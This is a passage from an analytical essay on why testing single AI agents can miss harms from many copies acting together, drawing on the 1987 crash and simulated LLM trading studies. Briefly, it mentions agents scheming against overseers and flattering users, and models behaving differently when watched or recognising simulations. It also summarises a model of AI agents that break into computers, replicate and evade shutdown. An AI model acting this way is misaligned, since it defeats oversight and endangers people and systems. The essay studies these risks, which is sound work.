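Single-agent tests work well if the agents are not coupled, meaning that E(π, n) = E₀ for every n. For example, if a thousand copies of a model each proofread a different person's letter, no copy's corrections affect another's work. A test on a large sample of letters gives the error rate, and the expected number of errors is that rate times the number of letters. Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, so the tester should also check how bad the worst day could be.

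Single-agent tests are also the natural way to find faults that involve one agent and its tools. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) puts scheming against overseers and flattery of users in this group, and separates them from risks that arise when one agent's output becomes another's input.

Even when agents are coupled, testing one can be enough if the test environment responds as it would to the whole population. A tester could multiply each of the agent's orders by 600 before calculating the new price. The agent would then face the price fall that 600 copies would cause, and the tester would see whether the agent sold again. For a fixed hedging rule with the same floor and end date in every account, this gives the same result as running all 600 copies.

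Counting one agent's order many times to represent many copies is less accurate when the copies behave differently. If 600 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to sell one unit, they will sell about 300 units, but one agent whose order counts 600 times will sell either 600 units or none.

The tester also needs information that the agent cannot provide. Three numbers determine the feedback gain: the fund's own selling, the insured share of the market, and the price impact. By testing one account, a vendor in 1987 could have measured only the first.

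### Groups that differ from their members

Three experiments with language models show how testing one agent can miss what a group does. In all three, agents influence one another by seeing one another's choices. None has a shared market, so the experiments support the general argument but don't indicate how far prices might fall.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 copies of a model. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a memory of its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

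When the only choices were Q and M, an agent with no memory showed no clear preference. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose M 50.8 percent of the time in 10,000 trials. But with all four models tested, the groups favoured one letter over the other.

The cause was how agents reacted to their first few rounds. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. When the two letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85 percent of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M about 56 percent of the time, which made M more likely to succeed and spread.

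The initial tests cannot rule out a very small preference from the start. With 10,000 trials, a true rate for M of 51.5 percent would be consistent with the result, and a group might amplify that preference. But the difference between 85 and 45 percent is much too large to explain that way.

Each agent already had this bias, and Ashery and colleagues could measure it by giving one agent a particular memory. The initial test missed it because the agent's memory was empty. A tester could try every possible memory, but with five remembered rounds there are 1,024 of them for two letters and 10 billion for ten. Running the group produces the memories that actually occur, so the tester does not have to guess them.

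Groups also abandoned one letter more easily than the other. Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding agents that always played the letter the group had not chosen. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to change its choice, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter switched without any such agents. The choice between letters is harmless, but Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should also test alignment at the level of the group.

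#### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one agent, usually from a group of 50, saw a list of the others' opinions and chose one to support. It had no memory of earlier steps. One formula fitted almost all the responses:

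probability of choosing A = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + b)]}

The variable m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. This β, unrelated to the earlier one, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and b is the agent's own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

If β is above 1 and b is small enough, the group can settle on either opinion. The limit for b is:

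√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. Suppose b is 0.2 for one pair of opinions and 0.3 for another. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69 percent of the time for the first pair and 77 percent for the second. The difference looks modest, but if 95 percent of the agents in each group start out supporting B, about 94 percent of the first group go on supporting B, while almost all of the second group move to A.

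Gennotte and Leland's market could also balance at more than one price. In both cases, a small difference in conditions determines whether the worse outcome is possible and, if it is, the starting point determines whether it happens.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can settle on either side, compared with about 60 percent for a version of Gemini and 30 percent for a version of ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues then checked 20 random pairs per model by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the side they would not normally choose. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that moved back.

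They call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of its usual choice, even for some pairs, such as cats and dogs, where neither answer is wrong. The agents also had only each other's opinions to go on, and several of the models ran with little or no reasoning before answering. Agents with evidence to consider might conform less.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that individual alignment does not guarantee collective alignment. But they made their prediction by measuring how individual agents respond to different majorities and putting those responses into a model of the group. A tester can learn a lot this way without running the full population. Only asking an agent for its opinion is less informative, because it gives just one point on the curve of the agent's responses to different majorities.

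#### Two alerts that looked alike

Magistrali and Shani's alert experiment shows how well this approach works in a harder case. Groups of 12 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decided whether to dismiss a security alert or send it to a person. Under their instructions, the agents earned rewards for matching their partners.

Two of the alerts concerned the same data transfer. A minor record was missing in the first and had arrived in the second, where it raised no concern. An isolated agent dismissed the first with a probability of 0.39 and the second with a probability of 0.34. In groups whose agents could see one another's decisions but not their reasons, the probability of dismissal was 0.28 higher for the second alert than for the first.

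The group's order is arguably better, because the second alert had more complete evidence for dismissal. Interaction therefore changed the result without clearly making it worse. The comparison is also sensitive to the test setup. The gap for isolated agents almost disappeared when the prompt listed dismissal first, and the gap for the group almost disappeared when agents could see one another's reasons.

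Magistrali and Shani also tried to predict a group's behavior by testing one agent. They gave the agent invented memories containing different numbers of dismissals, recorded its responses, and simulated a group that behaved the same way. For the second alert, this overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 0.18. When they took the responses from records of a real group instead, they predicted how it would behave after some agents began always voting to dismiss, and all three predictions were within 0.008 of the actual rate.

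The single-agent method predicted much better when the instructions explicitly forbade dismissing an alert with a required record missing. Its prediction was close even when half the agents always voted to dismiss. Clear rules may make it easier to predict a group's behavior from one agent's, though this evidence comes from one small model and one task. The hedging rule of 1987 was also clear, but the missing information was about the market.

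### Asking what happens if every copy does the same

If testers cannot reproduce the population, perhaps the agent can take the other copies into account. Before acting, it would estimate what would happen if every copy in its position did the same. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter proposed this kind of reasoning for players who know that they think alike, and called it superrationality. It suits copies of a model better than it suits people, because copies in the same position are likely to make the same decision.

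Anthropic already asks its models to reason in a partly similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining the same message sent by 1,000 different users. If a few might misuse the answer, Claude should weigh that harm against the benefit to the rest.

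This exercise covers differences between users, but it does not require Claude to consider how the answers affect one another. In the earlier thin market, where the price has reached 99, Claude would expect each fund to sell at 98.98 if it considered the funds separately. If it considered all 1,000 together, it would expect the price to drop to 79.

Two other passages of the constitution come closer to addressing this problem. One gives scale as a reason for caution before Claude acts on its own judgement, because errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". The other notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society, and it mentions the danger that everyone's views become alike. That harm would come from many answers combined, even though each might be reasonable. But neither passage explains what Claude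 should do when an action is right for one client and harmful if every copy takes it.

The best policy for an agent with many copies is often to act only some of the time. Suppose buyers can easily absorb 100 units, and 1,000 copies each want to sell one. If all of them sell, the price collapses, but if none do, 100 clients miss a harmless sale. Each copy should sell with a probability of one in ten. To calculate this, it needs a rough estimate of how many copies there are.

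### A test that gives the agent the number

A developer could test whether an agent uses this information. The agent would manage a $100 million insured fund in a market that has just fallen 1 percent. Each version of the prompt would be identical except for a statement about the other funds:

- no statement
- no other fund uses this model
- 1,200 funds use this model, with the same instructions and prices
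- 6,000 funds use this model, with the same instructions and prices
- 1,200 other funds hold shares and do not trade

The last version is a control. If the agent also sells less in that version, it is reacting to the mention of a crowd and has not understood that the crowd will act as it does. Half the runs should also include the formula for price impact, to separate agents that ignore the other copies from those that cannot work out how the copies' trades affect the price.

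The tester would run each version many times and record the agent's orders, because an agent may write sensibly about its copies and still sell as much as before. The tester could then judge the orders by the feedback formula. To keep the feedback gain at 0.5, the average sale must fall from 2.5 percent of the insured value to 1.25 percent with 1,200 funds and to 0.25 percent with 6,000.

Selling so little would leave the fund without the protection it wanted. The test should therefore include a decision, made before prices fall, about how much to hold in shares and whether to buy a real put. An agent that understood its situation would take less risk from the start than many insured pension funds did in 1987.

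An agent might also respond to the number by selling sooner, before its copies do. That would count as a failure, because the copies would all sell sooner too.

There is some reason to expect poor results. On average, the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested made little use of being told that the other player was an exact copy, but they did much better when told to choose at random. Another version of the test could therefore suggest choosing at random, to see whether the agent is unable to do so or only fails to think of it.

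### Not knowing the number

In actual use, an agent may not know how many copies of it are running or what they are doing. The number can change from minute to minute, and funds keep their positions secret. Nobody knew the total amount of portfolio insurance in 1987 either.

The developer is in a better position, because it can count the copies it runs and give its agents a rough figure. That may be enough, because being wrong by a third matters much less than mistaking 1,200 copies for one. But the developer cannot count copies of a downloadable model that other people run, or agents from other companies that follow similar rules. It would also have to decide how much to reveal about its customers' activity.

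### Who pays for holding back

A more serious difficulty is that an investor who is alone in not selling bears the loss. If the 1,000 funds in the thin market sell one after another in random order, and each sale lowers the price by 0.02, a fund that sells along with everyone else gets about 89 on average. The table shows what one fund ends up with, to the nearest point, if no more news arrives.

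| This fund | All the others hold | All the others sell |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 99 | 79 |
| Sells | 99 | 89 on average |

Holding costs the fund nothing if the others hold too, but about 10 points if they sell. A fund manager who cannot be sure the others will hold has good reason to sell. An agent that held to protect the market could also be breaking its client's instructions.

The usual reply is that copies of a model do not decide independently. If all 1,000 funds run the same model and reason in the same way, then realistically either they all hold and each is left with 99, or they all sell and each gets an average of 89. Holding is then better for every client as well as for the market.

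The reply depends on how much of the market the copies make up. Suppose they run 100 of the 1,000 funds and the other 900 sell. If the copies hold, each is left with a unit worth 81. If they sell too, they get 89 on average. In this example, holding leaves the copies better off only if they run more than half of the funds. If a less popular model held, its clients would lose money compared with selling, and most of the benefit would go to others.

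Holding costs less if prices later recover, but the agent cannot know in advance whether they will. If the bad news is real, the funds that held may lose even more.

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people. Safety codes apply to rival contractors too, so a contractor who obeys them doesn't lose the job to someone cheaper. But no such code limits how much every company's trading agents may sell in a falling market.

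Reasoning about copies therefore looks most useful where one developer's agents make up most of the traffic. Anthropic's job-queue experiment is a good example, because all the agents ran in one system and overloading it hurt them all. Each could have sent far fewer requests without losing its place to an outsider.

### What developers test now

Anderson reported on 26 August 2026 that AI companies' system cards, the documents that accompany new models, contained hardly any multi-agent tests. He named two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, and some cards report results from Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses.

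Neither exception is designed to find the kind of problem seen in 1987. A group test measures how well agents complete a task together, and a contest between businesses mainly shows how agents treat their rivals. To find harm from a shared policy, a developer would have to increase the number of agents that follow it and measure the effect on the whole market.

Anderson's account covers only what companies publish, and they may run other tests privately. They could report more from the single-agent tests they already know how to run. In a trading agent's system card, they could state how much it sells after prices fall by 1, 5 and 10 percent, and whether that changes when it is told how many copies are running. Someone who knew how much money the agents managed could then estimate their combined sales, much as Grossman wanted exchanges to do before the crash.

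## Testing whole populations of agents in simulation

A record of how much one agent sells after prices fall is also the first thing a tester needs for a population test. Ross and colleagues call for such tests alongside tests of single models. One way to run them is:

1. Record how one agent responds when something all the agents share, such as a price, changes. Repeat each situation many times, because a language model can act differently each time.
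2. Put many such agents in an environment that responds to their total action, so that each agent's orders change the price the others see.
3. Raise the number of agents and, separately, their share of everyone in the environment.
4. Vary when the agents act, which models they run on, and what they and the other participants know.
5. Find the point at which the result for the whole group turns bad.
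6. Add possible remedies and run the test again, recording what each remedy costs the agents' users.

The number of agents in a market and their share of its participants need separate tests, because adding agents is different from replacing existing buyers with them. *WolfSociety* (2026) varies both the size of a simulated financial society and the proportion of harmful agents in it to find the boundary at which the society collapses.

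The order in which agents act can matter too. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles assess invented credit applications one after another, each seeing the earlier opinions. Rearranging the same four agents changed the approval rate by at least 28 percentage points with a small model and at least 14 with a large one. Those agents influenced one another directly, but order also matters in a market, where whoever sells first gets the best price.

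### Putting a portfolio insurer through the test

In 1987 a vendor could have calculated one fund's response, because the rule was a formula. The sales given earlier, 2.5 or 8.6 percent of insured value after a 1 percent fall, do not look alarming for one fund. But managers could override the formula, as many did in October 1987, so a tester would also have had to ask them what they would do in a crash.

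Simulating many funds in one market requires a figure for price impact. Nobody knew the true figure, but a vendor could have tried several. The table uses the earlier feedback formula for a $3 trillion market in which funds sell 2.5 percent of insured value for each 1 percent fall in prices.

| Price fall when investors sell 1% of the market | Insured assets that would double a first fall | Insured assets at which a fall would not die out |
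|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600 billion | $1,200 billion |
| 5% | $120 billion | $240 billion |
| 10% | $60 billion | $120 billion |
| 20% | $30 billion | $60 billion |

Estimates of the total covered by portfolio insurance in October 1987 ranged from $60 billion to $100 billion. A vendor who trusted the usual research on price impact would have looked at the top row and felt safe, but the lower rows would at least have shown how much the result depended on the price impact assumed.

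The vendor could then have varied when the funds traded and how much buyers knew about the insurers' plans. Gennotte and Leland's model suggests that the same amount of insured assets can cause either a crash or a small dip, depending on what buyers know.

Some remedies, such as a lower multiplier, would have been easy to try in simulation. Under the constant-proportion rule, a $100 million fund with an $80 million floor and a multiplier of 3 sells about $1.2 million of shares after a 1 percent fall. With a multiplier of 2, it sells $0.4 million, so the market could hold three times as many such funds before each fall led to another at least as large. But each fund would start with $40 million in shares instead of $60 million and gain less if the market rose.

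Even a careful vendor would have had to guess the total value of insured assets, the amount held under informal stop-loss rules and the cash available to buy shares after a fall. A simulation could have shown which of these amounts mattered most, but not what the amounts were.

Simulations over October 1987 indicate that most insured portfolios would have fallen short of their promised values, according to the CFA Institute. After the crash, even a replay of one fund's rule showed the problem, because the price record by then included the insurers' own selling.

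### The simulation that came two years late

In 1989 Gew-rae Kim and Harry Markowitz, an economist best known for his theory of portfolio choice, published what was in effect a population test of the 1987 portfolio insurance rule. Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues repeated and extended it in *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*.

The market has 150 investors. Each starts with $100,000, half in shares and half in cash. Some are portfolio insurers who use the constant-proportion rule, with a multiplier of 2 and a floor at 75 percent of their starting wealth. The others are rebalancers, who try to keep half their wealth in shares, so they buy when prices fall. Investors review their holdings at random times, about once every five days, and their orders set the price.

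The response of one investor of each type is enough to predict roughly where trouble should start. After a 1 percent fall in price, an insurer wants to sell $500 of shares and a rebalancer wants to buy $250, so two rebalancers can absorb one insurer's sale. Sales and purchases therefore match when there are 50 insurers and 100 rebalancers. If there are 75 of each, the insurers want to sell twice as much as the rebalancers want to buy, so a fall in price leads to a further fall.

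In the simulation, trading volume and price swings were generally larger with 50 or 75 insurers than with none. With many more insurers, prices moved in cycles unlike those of any real market.

In the longer runs with 75 insurers, volatility was high at first but dropped sharply after about 15 periods of 65 trading days. Many investors had gone bankrupt, and after 100 periods 67 of the 75 insurers were gone. A tester who looked only at the later periods might wrongly conclude that the insurers had become harmless. The bankruptcies happened partly because the simulation added or removed up to $8,000 of each investor's cash at random. When Samanidou and colleagues raised the limit on deposits to $9,000, far fewer investors went bankrupt. With 1,500 investors, bankruptcies were also less common, and volatility was clearly higher with insurers than without them.

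Markowitz later built a more detailed simulator with two investment managers, including Bruce Jacobs, the early critic of portfolio insurance. Jacobs, Levy and Markowitz (2010) suggest in *Simulating Security Markets in Dynamic and Equilibrium Modes* that a model containing investors' actual strategies might have anticipated the crash. Their simulated market had 4,000 value investors, who tend to buy as prices fall, and fewer momentum investors, who buy after rises and sell after falls. With 400 momentum investors, prices were more volatile but stayed within bounds. With 800, the price of one share rose from $200 to $20 million.

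No real share would do that, so the simulation is a poor guide to how far prices would move or exactly how many momentum investors a market can have and remain stable. It is better evidence that a market can look stable and then change completely when one group only doubles in size.

Jacobs had identified the danger in a 1983 memo, without a simulation. Jacobs and Levy write in *Portfolio Insurance, Portfolio Theory, Market Simulation, and Risks of Portfolio Leverage* that his employer, Prudential, heeded the memo and decided not to offer the product. Reasoning alone was enough to make that decision, but not to work out how much money the rest of the market could insure safely.

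### Language models in a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports the fullest recent test of this kind. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and the model could buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock (one of three), the price change over the last five minutes, whether there was bad news about the company, and whether the agent had just bought its 300 shares or was already down 3 percent on them.

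Luna never traded without news. When the price had fallen 6 percent and DeepSeek was already losing money, it sold in 89 percent of cases. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sold in up to a third of cases if it was losing money. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything.

Wang and Saxena then turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to hundreds of simulated agents, each managing 300 shares and making a decision every four minutes. The market has one stock, whose true value is always $100. Sales lower the price, especially when it has recently been volatile. Value traders buy below $100 and sell above it. Each run lasts an hour, and each setting has 50 runs.

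In the run that most resembles 1987, a large trader, comparable to the seller in the 2010 flash crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. Nobody attacks the agents or feeds them false news. Without AI agents, the price falls 9.2 percent and soon recovers. The table shows the average deepest fall when agents using DeepSeek's measured responses are also in the market.

| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall |
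|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% |
| 200 | 13.8% |
| 400 | 17.3% |
| 800 | 23.7% |

The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares, little more than half of what the large seller sells, but they nearly double the fall. They sell two thirds of their clients' shares at least 5 percent below true value, and the clients end 6.9 percent worse off than if they had held their shares. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall is 10.8 percent. Luna agents, which ignore price changes, do not add to the fall.

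With a smaller shock, the result can change suddenly as the number of agents grows. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes normally lowers the price by 2.6 percent. With 200 DeepSeek agents, 32 percent of runs have a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5 percent. With 300 agents, 94 percent of runs have one.

These exact percentages depend on only nine answers from the model in each situation. Wang and Saxena checked how much this mattered by repeatedly drawing new sets of nine from the same answers. In the large crash, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most draws. The results for the small shock were much less certain. With 300 DeepSeek agents, it became a flash crash in 40 to 100 percent of runs.

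When a live model made each agent's decisions as a check, the results closely matched the simulation. But that check used Luna and a false news report. Luna does not sell because of a falling price alone, so the check provides little evidence about the DeepSeek result. The simulated agents also have no memory of earlier decisions, and the naming game showed that memory can change what a group does.

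#### Changing the timing and the buyers

Changing a single setting often had as much effect as adding agents. The next table shows the deepest fall in the large crash, again with DeepSeek's responses except where the models are mixed.

| Setting | No agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent decides every 1 to 10 minutes, on its own schedule | 9.2% | 13.3% |
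| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Three models mixed | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Faster agents make the crash worse because they sell while the first seller is still pushing the price down. Letting agents follow different schedules makes it less severe, though perhaps partly because those agents also act less often on average. In another test, each agent split its sale into four orders, and the price fell 11.2 percent with 400 agents.

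The value traders are probably the least realistic part of the simulated market. They always know what the stock is worth, never run out of money, and never wonder whether the sellers know something they don't. In October 1987 buyers had reason to worry about running out of money and about what the sellers knew, and prices did not recover within minutes. The simulation may therefore understate how far prices would fall in a real panic.

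#### Which remedies worked

Wang and Saxena added a trading pause like the one American exchanges use for large stocks. In the large crash, it halted trading twice per run on average and reduced the fall in price from 17.3 to 12.9 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. It had no effect in the smaller shock. When agents sold on false news, the pause did not start in any of 300 runs. The rule that triggers it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived gradually enough to pull the average down too.

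Hard limits enforced by ordinary software, which the model could not override, worked better. They prevented each agent from holding more than 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent. In the large crash, these limits reduced the fall to 9.2 percent, the same as without agents. In the smaller shock, the fall was still 3.3 percent, compared with 2.6 percent without agents. A separate rule, which blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, removed the agents' effect in both cases.

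A small change to the loss limit had the opposite result. When the software sold an agent's shares at a 3 percent loss instead of stopping the agent, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. Each sale pushed more agents to their own limits. This rule is the crude version of portfolio insurance, in which a fund sells everything at its floor. In a test on one account with recorded prices, it could easily look safer than a rule that leaves the client holding a falling stock.

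That client still bears a risk. Stopping the agent works well when the price is sure to return to $100. Wang and Saxena also tested a case where the true value fell permanently by 8 percent. Without the controls, the agents drove the price about 10 percent below its new value, and their clients ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held. With the controls, the price ended close to the new value. Halting the agents can therefore help even after real bad news, if other traders quickly recognise the new value and have the money to buy.

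The order freeze also interrupted trading in calm markets, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour because their own purchases moved the price enough to trigger it.

### When mixing agents helps

In the simulated crash, the market fell 12.8 percent with a mixed population of agents and 17.3 percent with DeepSeek alone. The mixture helped because a third of the agents used Luna, which does not sell on price changes, and using Luna for every agent would have helped more. Combining different models seems to have given no extra protection, since the average fall when the three models were tested separately was 12.4 percent.

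Giving agents different personalities had mixed results. Wang and Saxena told the models to act as five kinds of investor, from a cautious retiree to a momentum trader. With DeepSeek, this reduced the large crash from 17.3 to 14.1 percent. With Luna, it increased the fall from 9.2 to 12.7 percent and made the smaller shock cause a flash crash in every run, because some Luna agents were momentum traders who sold when prices fell.

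Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity itself can be harmful when a resource is scarce. He had seven language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The models came from three families and were old and tiny by current standards, which Johnson considers realistic for AI that runs in cars or medical devices.

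In each round, a model received the recent counts of agents requesting the resource and predicted the next count. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. The agent then followed the prediction or went against it, depending on a setting that it could adjust as it learned which choices won points. The scoring was the same as in Mori and Johnson's game.

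Diverse agents that learned almost never overloaded the resource when its capacity was above about half the number of agents, but when capacity was below half, they overloaded it more often than Johnson's simplest population did. In one version, the agents could also sense and join groups of similar agents, and they usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. A group of three stays within a capacity of four but overloads a resource with a capacity of two.

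The comparison with the simplest population is weaker evidence against diversity than it seems. Johnson calls that population identical models, but he calculated its results without running any models. In his calculation, each agent independently makes a request with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and a capacity of one, such a population overloads the resource in about 26 percent of rounds, while the agents that formed groups overloaded it in 91.5 percent.

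But setting the coin correctly requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and Johnson told his language models neither. The coins are also independent, whereas real copies of a model often make the same choice. Johnson also calculated results for identical agents that learn, and they did worst of all when the resource was scarce. So among agents that learn, diversity reduced overload even under scarcity.

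His study is therefore good evidence against the idea that a diverse, adaptive population is always safer than a simple one, but it does not show that copies of one language model are safer than a mixture of models. When capacity is scarce, agents that choose independently at random, at the right rate, may do better than either.

Jacobs and colleagues found another limit to diversity. All the investors in their simulated market estimated future returns from past ones. Some used daily prices, others monthly or quarterly ones, and they looked back over different periods. They still all bought after rises and sold after falls, and at least one share price always exploded.

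Diversity among hedging agents helps only if it changes whether and when they sell. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each want to sell one unit. Suppose buyers can absorb 100 units at a time. If the agents are divided equally among five models, each group of 200 is still too large, even if each model sells at a different time. Ten groups of 100 would be small enough, but only if no two groups sold at the same time.

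### A theory of population thresholds

Testing a small group of agents may not reveal what a larger group can do, even if the individual agents never become more capable. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue this using a mathematical model in *Ecology of AI Agents*. No experiment has yet shown that such a threshold in group size exists for real AI agents.

The model concerns agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. They work together, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. Some agents are also lost, for example when someone finds them and shuts them down. The population grows if

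chance of success > fraction lost ÷ agents added per existing agent after a success

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises with the number of agents, N, as follows:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−c)

Here N₀ is the size of the group that someone has tested, p₀ is its chance of success, and c measures how much the agents gain from working together. If p* is the chance of success at which additions equal losses, the population threshold is:

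N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p*)]^(1/c)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10 percent of the time. The population needs a 20 percent success rate to grow, and with c at 0.035, it reaches that rate at about 463 agents. The test would correctly find that a group of 16 shrinks, but a group of 500 of the same agents would grow.

The threshold is extremely sensitive to c. It is about 300 if c is 0.04 and almost 5,800 if c is 0.02. Measuring c with small groups would also be slow. If c is 0.035, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the chance of success only from 7.8 to 10 percent, and a tester would need roughly 2,600 attempts with each group size to detect that difference reliably. The model also assumes that larger groups are no easier to detect and never run short of computers to take over.

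Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings and measure how the agents' abilities change. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

Cooperation creates the threshold in this model, whereas portfolio insurers did harm without cooperating. But the advice to increase numbers gradually applies to both. In 1987, nobody decided how many funds would use the rule.

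### What a simulation cannot supply

How much AI agents' trades would move prices remains as uncertain as it was for portfolio insurers. The simulated crash involved a thinly traded stock, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper market. In one test with false news, a market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1 percent of the number of AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because such a crash would require all 1,500 agents to hold the same stock and act on one model's decisions.

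Developers also do not know how many similar agents their competitors run. False news caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, and in at most 10 percent with either of the other two models. With 200 agents drawn from all three models, the rate was 92 percent. Two developers could each test 100 agents, find little danger, and create a serious problem by releasing them into the same market.

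A central bank is better placed to add up the totals because it can ask many firms for their positions. The Bank of England has already done this in its system-wide exercise. In June 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is now working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study whether AI agents herd, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*.

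Breeden also said that AI models behave differently when someone is watching. An agent that recognises a simulation might sell less than it would with real money. All its copies would probably recognise the simulation too, so adding more agents to the test would not correct that error.

Models may also recognise a historical event. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false news report that had briefly shaken markets in 2013. With the original wording, Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases, and in most of the others it named the event or called the report a hoax. When they changed one name, it sold in 96 percent. A test that replayed the prices of October 1987 would have the same weakness, because any large model's training data includes accounts of the crash. Testers would need invented events, or at least different names, dates and price levels.

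The number of model calls required limits how realistic the agents can be. In an hour, 400 agents that each decide every four minutes make 6,000 decisions. Fifty runs would take 300,000 calls for a single combination of timing, buyers and remedies. Wang and Saxena needed only 324 calls per model for their main measurements because they reused the answers. A sensible compromise is to test many combinations with recorded responses, then run live agents near the point where the result turns bad, because small errors in the recorded responses matter most there.

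Testers also have to choose which events to simulate. With its original instructions, Luna passed both tests in which a large seller pushed down the price, but failed when every agent read the same false news. A computer can search through thousands of combinations of shocks and settings, but it will find only problems that the simulation can represent. In 2022, British pension funds were in trouble partly because it took days to move money to where it was needed. A simulation in which cash arrives instantly would have missed this problem, however many funds it contained.

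## Limiting and watching agents after deployment

Simulations will miss some failures, so some regulators want ways to contain those that no test predicted. In *Agents of change*, her June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said the question for financial stability was broadening from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do.

A limit built into the market acts on prices or orders, so whoever enforces it does not need to know which agents are selling or why. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, similarly argues for controlling agents through the payment system, because payments are easy to measure and detect and pass through relatively few companies, which can refuse access. Anthropic's job queue could also have been limited in this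 way. If its operator had accepted only one request per agent per second, the agents would have gained nothing by sending thirty.

Choosing the limit still requires some of the knowledge that the testers lacked. Developers may also test less carefully if they expect the exchange to stop any crash their agents start.

### Circuit breakers since 1988

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers in January 1988. It argued that a halt would give traders time to settle their debts and let exchanges attract buyers by publishing the imbalance of orders. It also thought halts would help dispel the "illusion of liquidity". It wanted trading in shares, futures and options to halt together, because selling in one market had spread to the others.

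In May a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators proposed specific levels, and the exchanges adopted them that October. The levels have changed several times since.

| In force from | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points on the Dow | 1 hour |
| | 400 points | 2 hours |
| February 1997 | 350 points on the Dow | 30 minutes |
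| | 550 points | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10% on the Dow | up to 1 hour |
| | 20% | up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| | 30% | the rest of the day |
| April 2013 | 7% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes |
| | 13% | 15 minutes |
| | 20% | the rest of the day |

Under the current rules, a fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close halts stock trading only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A halt in stock trading also halts index futures.

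These halts would not have helped much in the flash crash of 2010, when some shares collapsed but the index never fell far enough to stop the market. Regulators responded with price bands for single shares, which reached their present form in 2013. Trades must stay within 5 percent of the average price of the last five minutes for most large companies, and within 10 percent for most smaller ones. If a large company's average is $100, the lowest permitted price is usually $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the average down, a share can fall steadily without reaching the edge, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

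### What happened when trading stopped

The best evidence for halts comes from March 2020, when the 7 percent rule stopped the American market on four days early in the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 never fell 13 percent on any of those days. On three of them it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on the other it recovered to close about 5 percent down. A working group from the exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But its members helped run the system they were judging, and they could not observe how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt.

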